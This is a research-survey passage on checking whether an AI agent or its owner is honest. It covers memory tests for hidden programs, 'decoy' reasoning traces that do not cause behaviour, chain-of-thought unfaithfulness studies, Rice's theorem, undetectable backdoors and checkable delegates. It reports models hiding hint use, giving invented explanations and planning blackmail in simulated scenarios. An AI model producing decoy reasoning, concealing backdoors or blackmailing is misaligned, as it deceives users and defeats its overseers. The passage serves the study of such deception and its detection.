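Denying access to uninspected copies doesn't help when a copy can do harm without anything the peer controls. For example, a country whose inspected defence system keeps a promise not to attack may have a second system that isn't bound by it. The peer then needs evidence that no second system exists, which is much harder to get than evidence that a given program is running.

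One approach is to leave a machine no spare computing power to run a second program. If a peer knows the machine's total computing power and how much the approved agent needs, it can demand enough hard but easily checked calculations to use up the rest. The owner could defeat this by using a faster method of calculation than the peer knows about. An honest agent also has no spare capacity to defend itself while it complies.

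Memory may be easier to fill. The workshop summary mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND to build proofs of what a data centre is doing on proofs of memory erasure, or on tests in which a machine must answer questions about its memory. In a simple test, a peer might fill a machine's free memory with random data and later ask for pieces of it. Suppose a machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the approved agent needs 400. A hidden program that needs another 400 displaces two thirds of the random data, so ten random requests expose it with a probability of more than 99.99%. A second copy that shares the approved agent's weights might need only 10 extra gigabytes, and the peer would then need about 300 requests for a 99% chance of exposing it. The test also works only if the machine has no time to fetch the missing data from elsewhere.

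Undetected cheating does less harm under joint construction than when an agent trusts a faked DupocBot and loses the whole game. Suppose the stakes divide in proportion to resources, and one agent secretly holds back a share *w* and uses it to defect while the new, jointly built agent cooperates. The cheat gets 2 + *w* and its partner gets 2 − 3*w*. If the cheat holds back 10%, it gains 0.1 and its partner loses 0.3. The partner still does better than under mutual defection as long as *w* is below two thirds.

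All of these tests for hidden programs or resources depend on a list of what the other side owns. An owner can pass every memory test on the machines it has declared and still have a data centre that its peer doesn't know about.

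## Decoy transparency: a readable account that does not drive behaviour

Suppose Bobble proves to Alice that the assistant she inspected is the one that will handle her savings. The assistant writes out its reasoning before each transfer, and Alice finds nothing suspicious in it. She still doesn't know whether this reasoning determines where the money goes. If a different computation does, and the written reasoning is there to reassure her, then that reasoning is a decoy.

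Decoy transparency has three conditions:

- A peer can read the account that an agent gives of itself, such as its reasoning text, a log or a documented part of its code.
- That account doesn't cause the behaviour it appears to explain.
- The agent or its owner offers the account because the peer will believe it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception with a more precise condition about belief. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. In Alice's case, the statement is that the reasoning she reads decides the transfers, and the decision is to hand over her savings. An agent believes a statement, under this definition, if it acts as though the statement were true and would have acted differently if it had observed that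 the statement was false. We can therefore apply the definition to software without assuming anything about what the software experiences.

### What a decoy is not

A peer can discount a plain lie as it would any other claim, but a decoy passes for the internals themselves, so Alice thinks she no longer depends on anybody's word. A decoy also doesn't have to contain a false sentence, and *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) endorses the view that deception doesn't require saying anything false. The assistant's reasoning could consist entirely of correct remarks about interest rates and still be a decoy if the transfers depend on something else.

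Unlike a forged copy, a decoy is part of the system that acts, so attestation and cryptographic proofs will pass it.

Selective disclosure shows some real causes and leaves out others. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception in language models, has separate entries for omitting revealing steps and for reasoning that is technically valid but plays down whatever would look bad. Whether an account is selective or a decoy depends on which decision it is supposed to explain. If an assistant's written reasoning drives its routine transfers but not a theft, that reasoning is a partial account of the assistant's behaviour as a whole and a decoy for the theft.

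Finally, a readable account can be unfaithful, in that it doesn't cause the behaviour, even when nobody offers it to mislead. Most of the evidence on language models concerns accounts that may be of this kind.

### A trace that has drifted

The definition is harder to apply to an agent that has changed. Suppose that a model's written reasoning determined its answers early in training, but the model later learned to reach its answers another way and kept writing the same kind of text.

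If nobody has noticed that the text doesn't drive the assistant's behaviour, the text is merely unfaithful. It becomes a decoy if Bobble finds out and keeps showing it to customers as the assistant's reasoning, even though nothing inside the assistant has changed. So we can't always tell whether an account is a decoy by examining the agent alone.

A harder case has no informed party. Suppose that training preserved the reassuring text because the people or programs grading it rated it convincing. The text is then there because readers believe it, though nobody intends to deceive them, much as a harmless fly has stripes because birds take it for a wasp. It makes more sense to count this text as a decoy, even though a strict reading would exclude it, because Alice faces the same danger either way. The text follows what readers like to see instead of what the assistant does. The condition about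 belief should then cover any account that has its content because readers believe it, whether an owner, the agent or the training process brought this about.

### When a decoy pays

The following condition is an illustration and not a published result. Let *T* be what an agent's owner gets if a decoy succeeds and *R* what it gets by being honest. The peer detects the decoy with probability *d*, and the owner then loses a penalty *L*, which can include future business. Keeping up the decoy costs *k*. A decoy pays if

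(1 − *d*)*T* − *dL* − *k* > *R*,

which is the same as *d* < (*T* − *R* − *k*)/(*T* + *L*).

In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, *T* is 150 and *R* is 25, in thousands of dollars. With no penalty and no cost, *d* must be at least 5/6, the same minimum as for any other way of cheating Alice. If inspections miss more than one decoy in six, she can't deter Bobble by detection alone, even if she inspects every time.

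| Penalty | Decoy pays if *d* is below, at no cost | Decoy pays if *d* is below, at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 350 | 25% | 20% |
| 1,100 | 10% | 8% |
| 12,350 | 1% | 0.8% |

A higher penalty can make up for poor detection, but the penalty needed grows quickly. Each time the chance of detection halves, the sum of the penalty and 150 has to double. If Alice detects one decoy in a hundred, Bobble must stand to lose more than $12 million over a $100,000 account, which may be more than a small company has. The table also treats the chance of detection as fixed. If Alice chooses how often to look, a higher penalty lets her look less often, as the fine did in the original game.

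False alarms limit the penalty further. Suppose one honest assistant in ten fails the inspection and its owner also pays the penalty, *L*. Honest dealing then earns 0.9 × 25 − 0.1*L* on average, so honest owners would stop offering their assistants if the penalty were above 225. At a penalty of 225, the owner of a costless decoy breaks even if Alice detects 40% of decoys. She needs to detect at least that many, because deterring decoys at a lower detection rate would take a penalty that honest owners wouldn't accept. Deterrence therefore depends partly on how often honest agents give unfaithful accounts.

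### Do models mention what influences them?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and applies a similar design to 12 open-weight models:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and the experimenter records its answer and reasoning.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
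3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A second model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models in Young's study ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, averaging 69.7% over 10,276 cases. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained very little of the difference between models.

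| Hint | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. A different way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an average of 82.6%. Some of the switches may also have been accidental, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. The studies are good evidence that reasoning often omits an influence, but they don't establish a reliable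 rate for any model.

What a peer can learn also depends on whether it reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A rough keyword search found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a model that has to pick one of four options may leave the hint out of its answer simply because the task doesn't call for an explanation.

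In the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, increased the model's use of hints, but its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This bears on the drifted trace because training changed the model's behaviour without changing its account of that behaviour.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no artificial hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such reasoning on standard benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

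### An explanation that describes a different method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internals of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from *features*, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features contributed to a given output. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that its output changed as expected.

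When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

That explanation gives the right answer and describes a valid method, but not the one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, while it learns to do arithmetic by a different process. Nothing ensures that the model's explanation matches its calculation, and nobody benefits when they differ.

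In a second, more suspicious-looking example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. A user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and presented 0.8 as the cosine, because 5 times 0.8 is 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the intermediate steps changed to fit. On a problem that required the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it did so correctly whatever the user suggested.

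The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. The examples show that such mismatches occur in this 2024 model, but not how common they are.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Some reasoning is unfaithful because it comes too late to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer before its chain of thought was finished. They compared the probes with a monitor, another language model that was given only the text.

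On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B long before the monitor could, while the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text was much closer to its internal state. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve, where zero means they improve together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the contrast was smaller, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

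Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several model families. The answer often settles abruptly, and the steps written after that point leave its probability unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A peer should therefore give little weight to deliberation late in a trace, even if it looks careful.

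Boppana and colleagues also found that the largest DeepSeek model settles on its answers to easier questions earlier than the smaller ones do. This suggests that drift could happen when a more capable successor no longer needs reasoning that an earlier model depended on. But they compared different models rather than following one model through training.

### Changing the account to see whether behaviour follows

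The direct way to test whether an account causes behaviour is to change only the account and see whether the behaviour changes to match. If the assistant's reasoning causes its behaviour and Alice changes a step to support a different transfer, the assistant should make that transfer.

The test works best if the experimenter knows in advance what the new behaviour should be. Otherwise, a change in behaviour may show only that the edit confused the model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses tasks in which every edit has one correct consequence, such as grading with a rubric whose item scores add up to the final mark.

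Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two versions of the test on small Qwen3 models. Each problem is a chain of invented facts. One fact leads from entity A to entity B, the next from B to C, and so on for two to six steps, and the model writes down each entity it reaches. The researchers then replace one of these, say B, with another entity for which the facts imply a different final answer. They do this in two ways:

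- *Text editing* changes the written step and lets the model continue from there.
- *Activation patching* leaves the written step alone. It replaces the model's activations at those words with activations from a run in which the step had the other result.

In the model with 4 billion parameters, text editing produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases and activation patching in 76.9%. Patching at a random place in the text produced it in only 11.3%, and patching the original fact in the prompt, which should be about as effective as any patch can be, in 83%. Most of the written steps in these problems therefore do help cause the answer.

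Text editing may give a higher figure because the model can reread the altered text and follow it, even if it wouldn't otherwise have relied on that step. The difference was 20 percentage points on the easiest problems and under 7 on the hardest, so text editing was most misleading where the model performed best. The 1.7-billion-parameter model depended less on its steps. Activation patching changed its answer as predicted in 68.4% of two-step problems but 29.7% of six-step ones.

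The test can also show that two accounts from the same agent are not equally reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the models' reasoning a reason to leave out the obvious choice, such as Einstein. The obvious choice appeared in more than 99% of ordinary lists but in only 7% to 44% of lists after the insertion, so the reasoning influenced the answer. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans and the models were asked to explain the omission, they acknowledged that reason in 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise usually gave an unrelated, respectable one. A peer that can see the reasoning should trust it more than the agent's later explanation.

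### What the test can miss

An edit can have too little effect as well as too much. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage it had little effect, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An edit may therefore fail only because the new sentence was unlike what the model would have written there.

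The model may also write a deleted step again a few sentences later, and the step then looks unimportant because the answer stays the same. To rule this out, Macar and colleagues keep regenerating the text until the idea no longer appears. On this stricter test, sentences that planned the blackmail had the most effect. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost none, although a reader might well have taken survival for the motive.

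More seriously, an account can pass the test and still leave out the real cause. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave increasingly long portions of it to the same model without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. So the reasoning did cause the answer, but the hint had shaped the reasoning through many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider. Editing the reasoning would show that it affects the answer, but not why it took that direction. To find such an influence, an experimenter must already suspect the cause and vary it as well as the account.

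Inserting a reason also tests something different from removing one. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) distinguishes between an answer that depends on the concepts in the reasoning and one that those concepts can merely steer. Hao and colleagues' insertions show that reasoning can steer an answer, but not that the models depend on their own reasoning when nobody interferes. If a hidden computation is enough to produce the same action, removing the written reasoning changes nothing, even if that reasoning would also have been enough on its own.

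The test also covers only the cases somebody runs it on. The assistant's reasoning may determine what it does with every transfer Alice tries in a sandbox, but with none above $50,000. To run the test, Alice must be able to edit the reasoning and rerun the assistant, preferably with access to its activations, so a peer that receives only a finished trace can't run it. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because the public can't see those models' reasoning.

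### Evidence of strategy

These results show accounts that are incomplete or wrong about what causes the behaviour. A strategic decoy must also be an account that has its particular content because observers believe it, so none of these results is by itself evidence of one.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the difference with a system that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the system trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits to doing so. In a quarter of runs, it trades and then denies it. The denial looks deceptive, but nothing in the system selects it for its effect on the listener.

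Shkolnikov proposes comparing a false report that benefits the model, such as denying an illegal trade it made, with one that doesn't, such as confessing to a trade it never made. If the model favours the false report only when it is beneficial, the benefit probably plays a part. The evidence is stronger if the preference also changes with what the listener already knows, since a listener who knows the truth can't be misled. The comparison should use the model's probabilities for each report, because a single false statement can result from random sampling. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism, but also cases in which the listener's information affected the preference for a deceptive answer.

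An experimenter can apply the same idea to a decoy by keeping the task fixed and varying the reader. The reader might rely on the assistant's account, already know the truth, or be absent, and the experimenter would run the causal test in each case. If the account stops matching the behaviour mainly when the reader would believe a false account and an honest one would lose the deal, that is evidence of strategy. The story about carrying the 1 would presumably be just as wrong for every reader.

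Existing results are mixed on whether models leave out their real reasons in order to look good. If they did, they should be least willing to mention improper hints, but in Young's data they mentioned unauthorised access most often and their own supposed earlier answer least often. Nor would this motive explain the sentences about self-preservation that don't drive the blackmail, since they make the model look worse. On the other hand, Hao and colleagues' models acknowledged a respectable inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases, far more often than they acknowledged the hatred of humans. We would expect this pattern if the models were concealing their reasons, but a model might also fall back on an ordinary explanation because the inserted sentence is so unlike anything it would normally write.

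*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that staged experiments have a further weakness, because a model placed in a fictional scenario may be playing a role without intending to mislead anyone. It found that larger and newer models considered most of the scenarios in one widely used test unconvincing. Shkolnikov adds that a deceptive strategy may come from the prompt or the training data rather than the model. Role-play is the more serious problem for Alice, since an assistant that treats her test as fiction may behave differently when the money is real. The source of the strategy doesn't matter to her, because a decoy harms her just as much whether Bobble ordered it or the assistant devised it.

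## What no inspector can decide, and what an agent can make checkable

Tests of an assistant's reasoning cover only the cases that Alice thinks of trying. No tool that reads code can correctly report, for every assistant, whether that assistant would ever steal.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose Alice bought this tool. Bobble could then write an assistant that contains a copy of the tool, runs that copy on the assistant's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The assistant would steal if the tool answered "never steals" and behave if it answered "steals", so the tool would be wrong either way.

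The example is an instance of Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to what a program does, such as never stealing, but not to properties of its text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

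CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) describes another program that defeats such a tool. This program runs a second program and then does something unsafe, so it is unsafe only if the second program ever finishes. For example, Bobble's assistant might work honestly while searching in the background for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and steal from Alice if it finds one. Since 1742, mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists, so Alice could understand every line of the assistant's code and still not know whether it will ever steal from her.

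Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for all programs but not a proof about a particular one. CooperateBot, for example, plainly cooperates. CSER makes this point, as do the replies to a forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, which argued that agents can't reliably learn anything important from each other's source code. A tool can also avoid mistakes by sometimes giving no answer. DupocBot works this way, defecting whenever it finds no proof.

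Strictly, the theorem also doesn't apply to machines with finite memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network with a fixed input size always finishes its computation, so an inspector could in principle try every input. But a 300-bit input, which is fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that runs the network in a loop may also never finish, unless its designer limits the number of steps.

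### When a proof is too long to find

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to illustrate a further problem for a peer that searches for proofs up to a fixed length. When AntiBot meets its own copy, it searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false.
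2. A sound system can't do that, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of up to *k* characters.

A longer proof does exist, because somebody could check every text of up to *k* characters and show that none is the proof AntiBot wants. But a peer whose own limit is *k* won't find it. So proving that a search failed can take more work than the search itself. Nobody knows how much more, and this open problem left nine of Duclaux and colleagues' pairings unsettled. Logicians have shown that proving the system has no contradiction derivable in up to *n* characters takes at least *n*^ε characters, for some ε above zero. They don't know whether a proof of about *n* characters exists.

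This can prevent cooperation even between two programs designed to cooperate. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every opponent except one whose text is exactly CupodBot's, but it uses a proof search to make the comparison. DupocBot can cooperate with it only after proving that this search fails, and it is an open question whether that proof fits within DupocBot's limit. If CupodTrollBot compared the texts directly, as CliqueBot does, a short proof would exist. Its author would have written the same behaviour in a form that another agent can check.

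### What cryptography can hide

An author can also try to hide how a program works. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. But *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a weaker kind of obfuscation can efficiently hide which of two programs with the same length and behaviour was the original. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer using certain training methods can hide behaviour in a model that no efficient inspection will find, even with access to the weights and training data.

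*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of hiding fails if the behaviour enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. An inspector with the weights and as many labelled examples as the trainer used can work out what triggers the behaviour by repeating the training procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no hidden behaviour both worked and resisted reconstruction. This doesn't help Alice much, because she would need examples of the inputs that set off a theft, and the weights alone don't give her those. Bobble also trains its own model, so it can change more than the labels.

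### The argument from refusal

All of these limits concern a peer that has to judge whatever program the other side chose. But Alice doesn't have to deal with every program. She can turn away any assistant she can't check and leave Bobble to produce one that she can. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent gains from the deal, as Bobble does if Alice trusts its assistant.
2. The peer can afford to refuse, as Alice can because walking out costs her nothing.
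3. The peer can recognise a checkable agent. Alice doesn't have to search for a proof, because Bobble can deliver one along with the code. She only has to check its steps, which always comes to an end.
4. The agent knows what the peer will accept.
5. There is a checkable version of the agent that can do the job, and switching to it costs the owner less than the deal is worth.

If all five hold, Bobble's best choice is to supply a checkable assistant. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Alice isn't trying to classify every assistant correctly. She never accepts a dishonest one, though she will reject many honest ones. She also doesn't have to think badly of the assistants she rejects, as she would if she treated silence as a sign of guilt.

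Languages such as Coq and Idris already enforce a rule like this. They accept a program only if an automatic check establishes that it will halt, as a reply to *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* explains. The check also rejects some programs that would have halted, and programmers have to rewrite them.

Demanding a proof also protects against hidden behaviour better than inspection does. *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post on cooperation between AI systems, raises the concern that an agent could rewrite itself to look legible and plant an undetectable trigger in the new version. But if the proof has to cover every input, including the trigger, Bobble can't supply a valid one for an assistant that sometimes steals.

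### Where the argument can fail

The peer may need the deal too much to refuse. Suppose walking out costs Alice *w* thousand dollars, perhaps because she can't manage her savings herself. If an unreadable assistant steals with probability *p*, she expects to gain 25 − 125*p* thousand dollars by trusting it, so she will trust it if *p* is below (25 + *w*)/125. When *w* is 0, the limit is 20%, as before. When *w* is 50, it is 60%, and when *w* is 100, even trusting an assistant that is certain to steal leaves her no worse off than walking out. An owner who knows that she will accept an unreadable assistant has no reason to pay for a checkable one.

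Alice could try to commit to refusing, for instance by using a readable program to make the decision, but she would then lose out if nobody offered a checkable assistant. A powerful agent whose peers depend on it can therefore stay opaque and still make deals.

To become checkable, an agent may also have to give up some of its abilities. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most extreme version of this argument. It defines a general intelligence as a system that can compute anything a computer can and can keep rewriting itself. It then argues that no algorithm can determine, from the fact that such a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Limiting the system to finite hardware doesn't solve this, because checking one configuration doesn't cover the others the system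 might turn into. Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve it either, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would be one itself and would need its own supervisor. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem and has the same gap. It rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but an agent could restrict itself to rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such restrictions as sacrifices, but the theorem doesn't measure how much ability an agent gives up. CSER argues that the loss may be small, since even a system that surpassed humans at everything they routinely do wouldn't have to run arbitrary programs. Alice also needs to know only what can happen to her account until she gets her money back, not what the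 assistant will be like in ten years.

The most serious objection is that a trained neural network may have no checkable form. Its designers didn't write down the rule it follows, so there may be nothing short enough to prove things about. Bobble can respond by leaving the network as it is but no longer letting it make the decision.

### Legible delegates

Bobble can give the decision to a legible delegate, a simple program that Alice can check. The forum post *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* similarly suggests that an agent doesn't have to be fully transparent, as long as it reveals a self-contained, easily verified mechanism that can make it cooperate. The post also suggests that a group could leave the choice to one process or leader that all its members can read. This simplifies the logic but invites manipulation if the members don't verify carefully.

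Using a delegate can address the objection about ability, because the agent restricts itself in one matter and keeps the rest of its cognition. The agent can also write a new delegate for each deal, which helps if different peers accept different kinds of proof. The agent doesn't have to expose its minimum price or its other plans.

The programs in a program equilibrium act as delegates that choose for their owners, as Oesterheld notes in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write such programs to play on their behalf. The models' own policies are opaque, but anyone can audit the programs they submit. The paper reports that populations of these models approach approximate program equilibria.

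In these games, the rules carry out whatever the program chooses, but elsewhere nothing does so automatically. Nisan Stiennon makes this point in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, using the familiar fraud in which an agent shows a peer DupocBot and then defects. The DupocBot does exactly what its code says, but it doesn't control anything.

A delegate binds its owner only if the decision and the resources at stake both pass through it.

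| Arrangement | Does the delegate bind Bobble? |
|---|---|
| The delegate holds the only password to Alice's account | yes |
| The delegate approves transfers, but the assistant has the password too | no |
| The delegate recommends a transfer and a Bobble employee makes it | no |
| The delegate decides alone, using prices that Bobble reports | only if Alice can check the prices |
| The delegate decides alone, but Bobble can replace it | only until Bobble does |

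The delegate doesn't have to control everything Bobble could take. Suppose Bobble keeps direct access to an expense account, and the delegate pays Bobble its $25,000 share of the profit only if no money is missing. Stealing from the account is then worthwhile only if it holds more than $25,000. Alice can therefore tolerate some access outside the delegate, as long as she knows how much money Bobble can reach that way.

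A delegate is less useful when the decision takes skill, because no ten-line program can invest $100,000 well. Bobble can instead have the network pick the investments and the delegate block any transfer that breaks a fixed rule. Melo and colleagues describe a general version, in which a filter checks each output of a network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combination obeys the rule whatever happens inside the network, though it runs more slowly and the replacements may make it less useful.

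The filter can enforce only rules it can evaluate itself. A rule that money may go only to approved stockbrokers would prevent outright theft, but it wouldn't stop the network from buying worthless shares that Bobble's friends are selling. To prevent that, the delegate would need to know what shares are worth, and it might have to be as complicated as the network.

### Networks that write checkable programs

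Much has been written about superintelligences proving things about each other's source code, but Joey Marcellino objected on LessWrong that this "code" will probably be a neural network, for which such proofs may take far too much computation. Someone replying to him doubted that the most advanced agents would still be neural networks deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A commenter on *Proof of Collusion* expected formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard and to arrive only after the most dangerous period had passed.

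None of them offers evidence, and there may be none about systems that nobody has built. The dispute matters less if using delegates works, because then only the part that makes the decision has to be an ordinary program.

In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark goes further and proposes having the most powerful networks turn what they know into verified software, rather than deploying the networks themselves. A person writes a formal specification of what the software should do. The network writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small checker, about 300 lines of code, confirms the proof. The person doesn't need to understand the program or trust the network.

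Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded at this task in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the systems were given the program and only had to write the proof, their success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from November 2025 and are probably out of date.

However, a proof shows only that an agent meets its specification. If Alice's specification doesn't rule out buying the overpriced shares, a verified assistant may still buy them. Two agents with opposed interests would also have to agree on a specification, and each would look for gaps that favour its own side.

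The larger uncertainty is how much of a network's ability can be translated into code. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. That is plausible for steering a rocket, which engineers already write code to do, but much less clear for negotiating or judging character, which people do well without being able to state the rules they follow. If these skills stay inside the network, an owner who wants to use them must let the network act, and its peers will have to inspect the network itself.

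## How well inspection finds hidden aims in present models

With the payoffs in Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice gains by trusting Bobble's assistant if it is less than 20% likely to defect. An inspection is therefore good enough if fewer than one in five of the assistants that pass it are deceptive.

### How low the miss rate must be

The following example is illustrative, and only the payoffs and the inspection fee come from the trust game. Let *s* be the share of assistants that are deceptive. The miss rate *m* is the share of deceptive assistants that pass the inspection, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of honest ones that fail it. Of all assistants, a share *sm* are deceptive and pass, and a share (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) are honest and pass. The chance that an assistant is deceptive although it passed is

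*sm* / (*sm* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)).

This is below one fifth if

*m* < (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)/(4*s*).

If half of all assistants are deceptive and 5% of honest ones fail, the miss rate must be below 0.95/4, or about 24%.

| Share of assistants that are deceptive | Miss rate must be below, with 5% false alarms | Miss rate must be below, with 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | 29% |
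| 50% | 24% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.24% | 0.13% |

If fewer than 20% of assistants are deceptive, Alice can trust one without inspecting it. As deception becomes more common, inspection has to meet a much stricter requirement. False alarms affect that requirement less, but they make her lose deals with honest assistants.

A miss rate of 24% makes it reasonable to trust an assistant that has passed, but the inspection isn't worth buying at that rate. If half of all assistants are deceptive and the false alarm rate is 5%, Alice expects to gain 0.475 × $25,000 − 0.5*m* × $100,000 before the fee, where *m* is the miss rate. This gain covers a $7,000 fee only if the miss rate is below about 10%.

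False alarms also make Bobble slightly harder to deter, because an honest assistant loses 5% of its deals to them. Even if Alice inspects every time, she has to keep the miss rate below about 15.8%, compared with about 16.7% without false alarms.

### Predicting a program's moves from its code

Short programs are the easiest thing to inspect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* includes a test of how well language models predict what such programs will do. The test uses 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a strategy's Python code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

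They also changed the code to remove hints. In the masked version, generic labels replace the strategy names. In the obfuscated version, random strings replace every name in the program, including variable and function names. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The last three models were told to reason step by step, which the first two do without being told.

| | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
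|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did almost as well without the names, so they must have been following the program's logic. All of these models are now old, and current ones are probably better at this.

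Masking is a mild form of obfuscation, however, because it leaves the program's structure intact, unlike encryption or deliberately tangled code. The accuracy figures also combine misses and false alarms. If o4-mini's 12% error rate on masked code applied equally to cooperative and uncooperative programs, o4-mini would meet Alice's requirement when half of all programs are uncooperative.

A peer that holds a short program can also run it, as the researchers did. Reading is more useful when a few runs can't show what the program does, for instance because it makes random choices. The models were significantly less accurate on such programs.

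### Auditing models with a planted aim

Neural networks are harder to test because nobody has a list of their real aims. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden aim or habit and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

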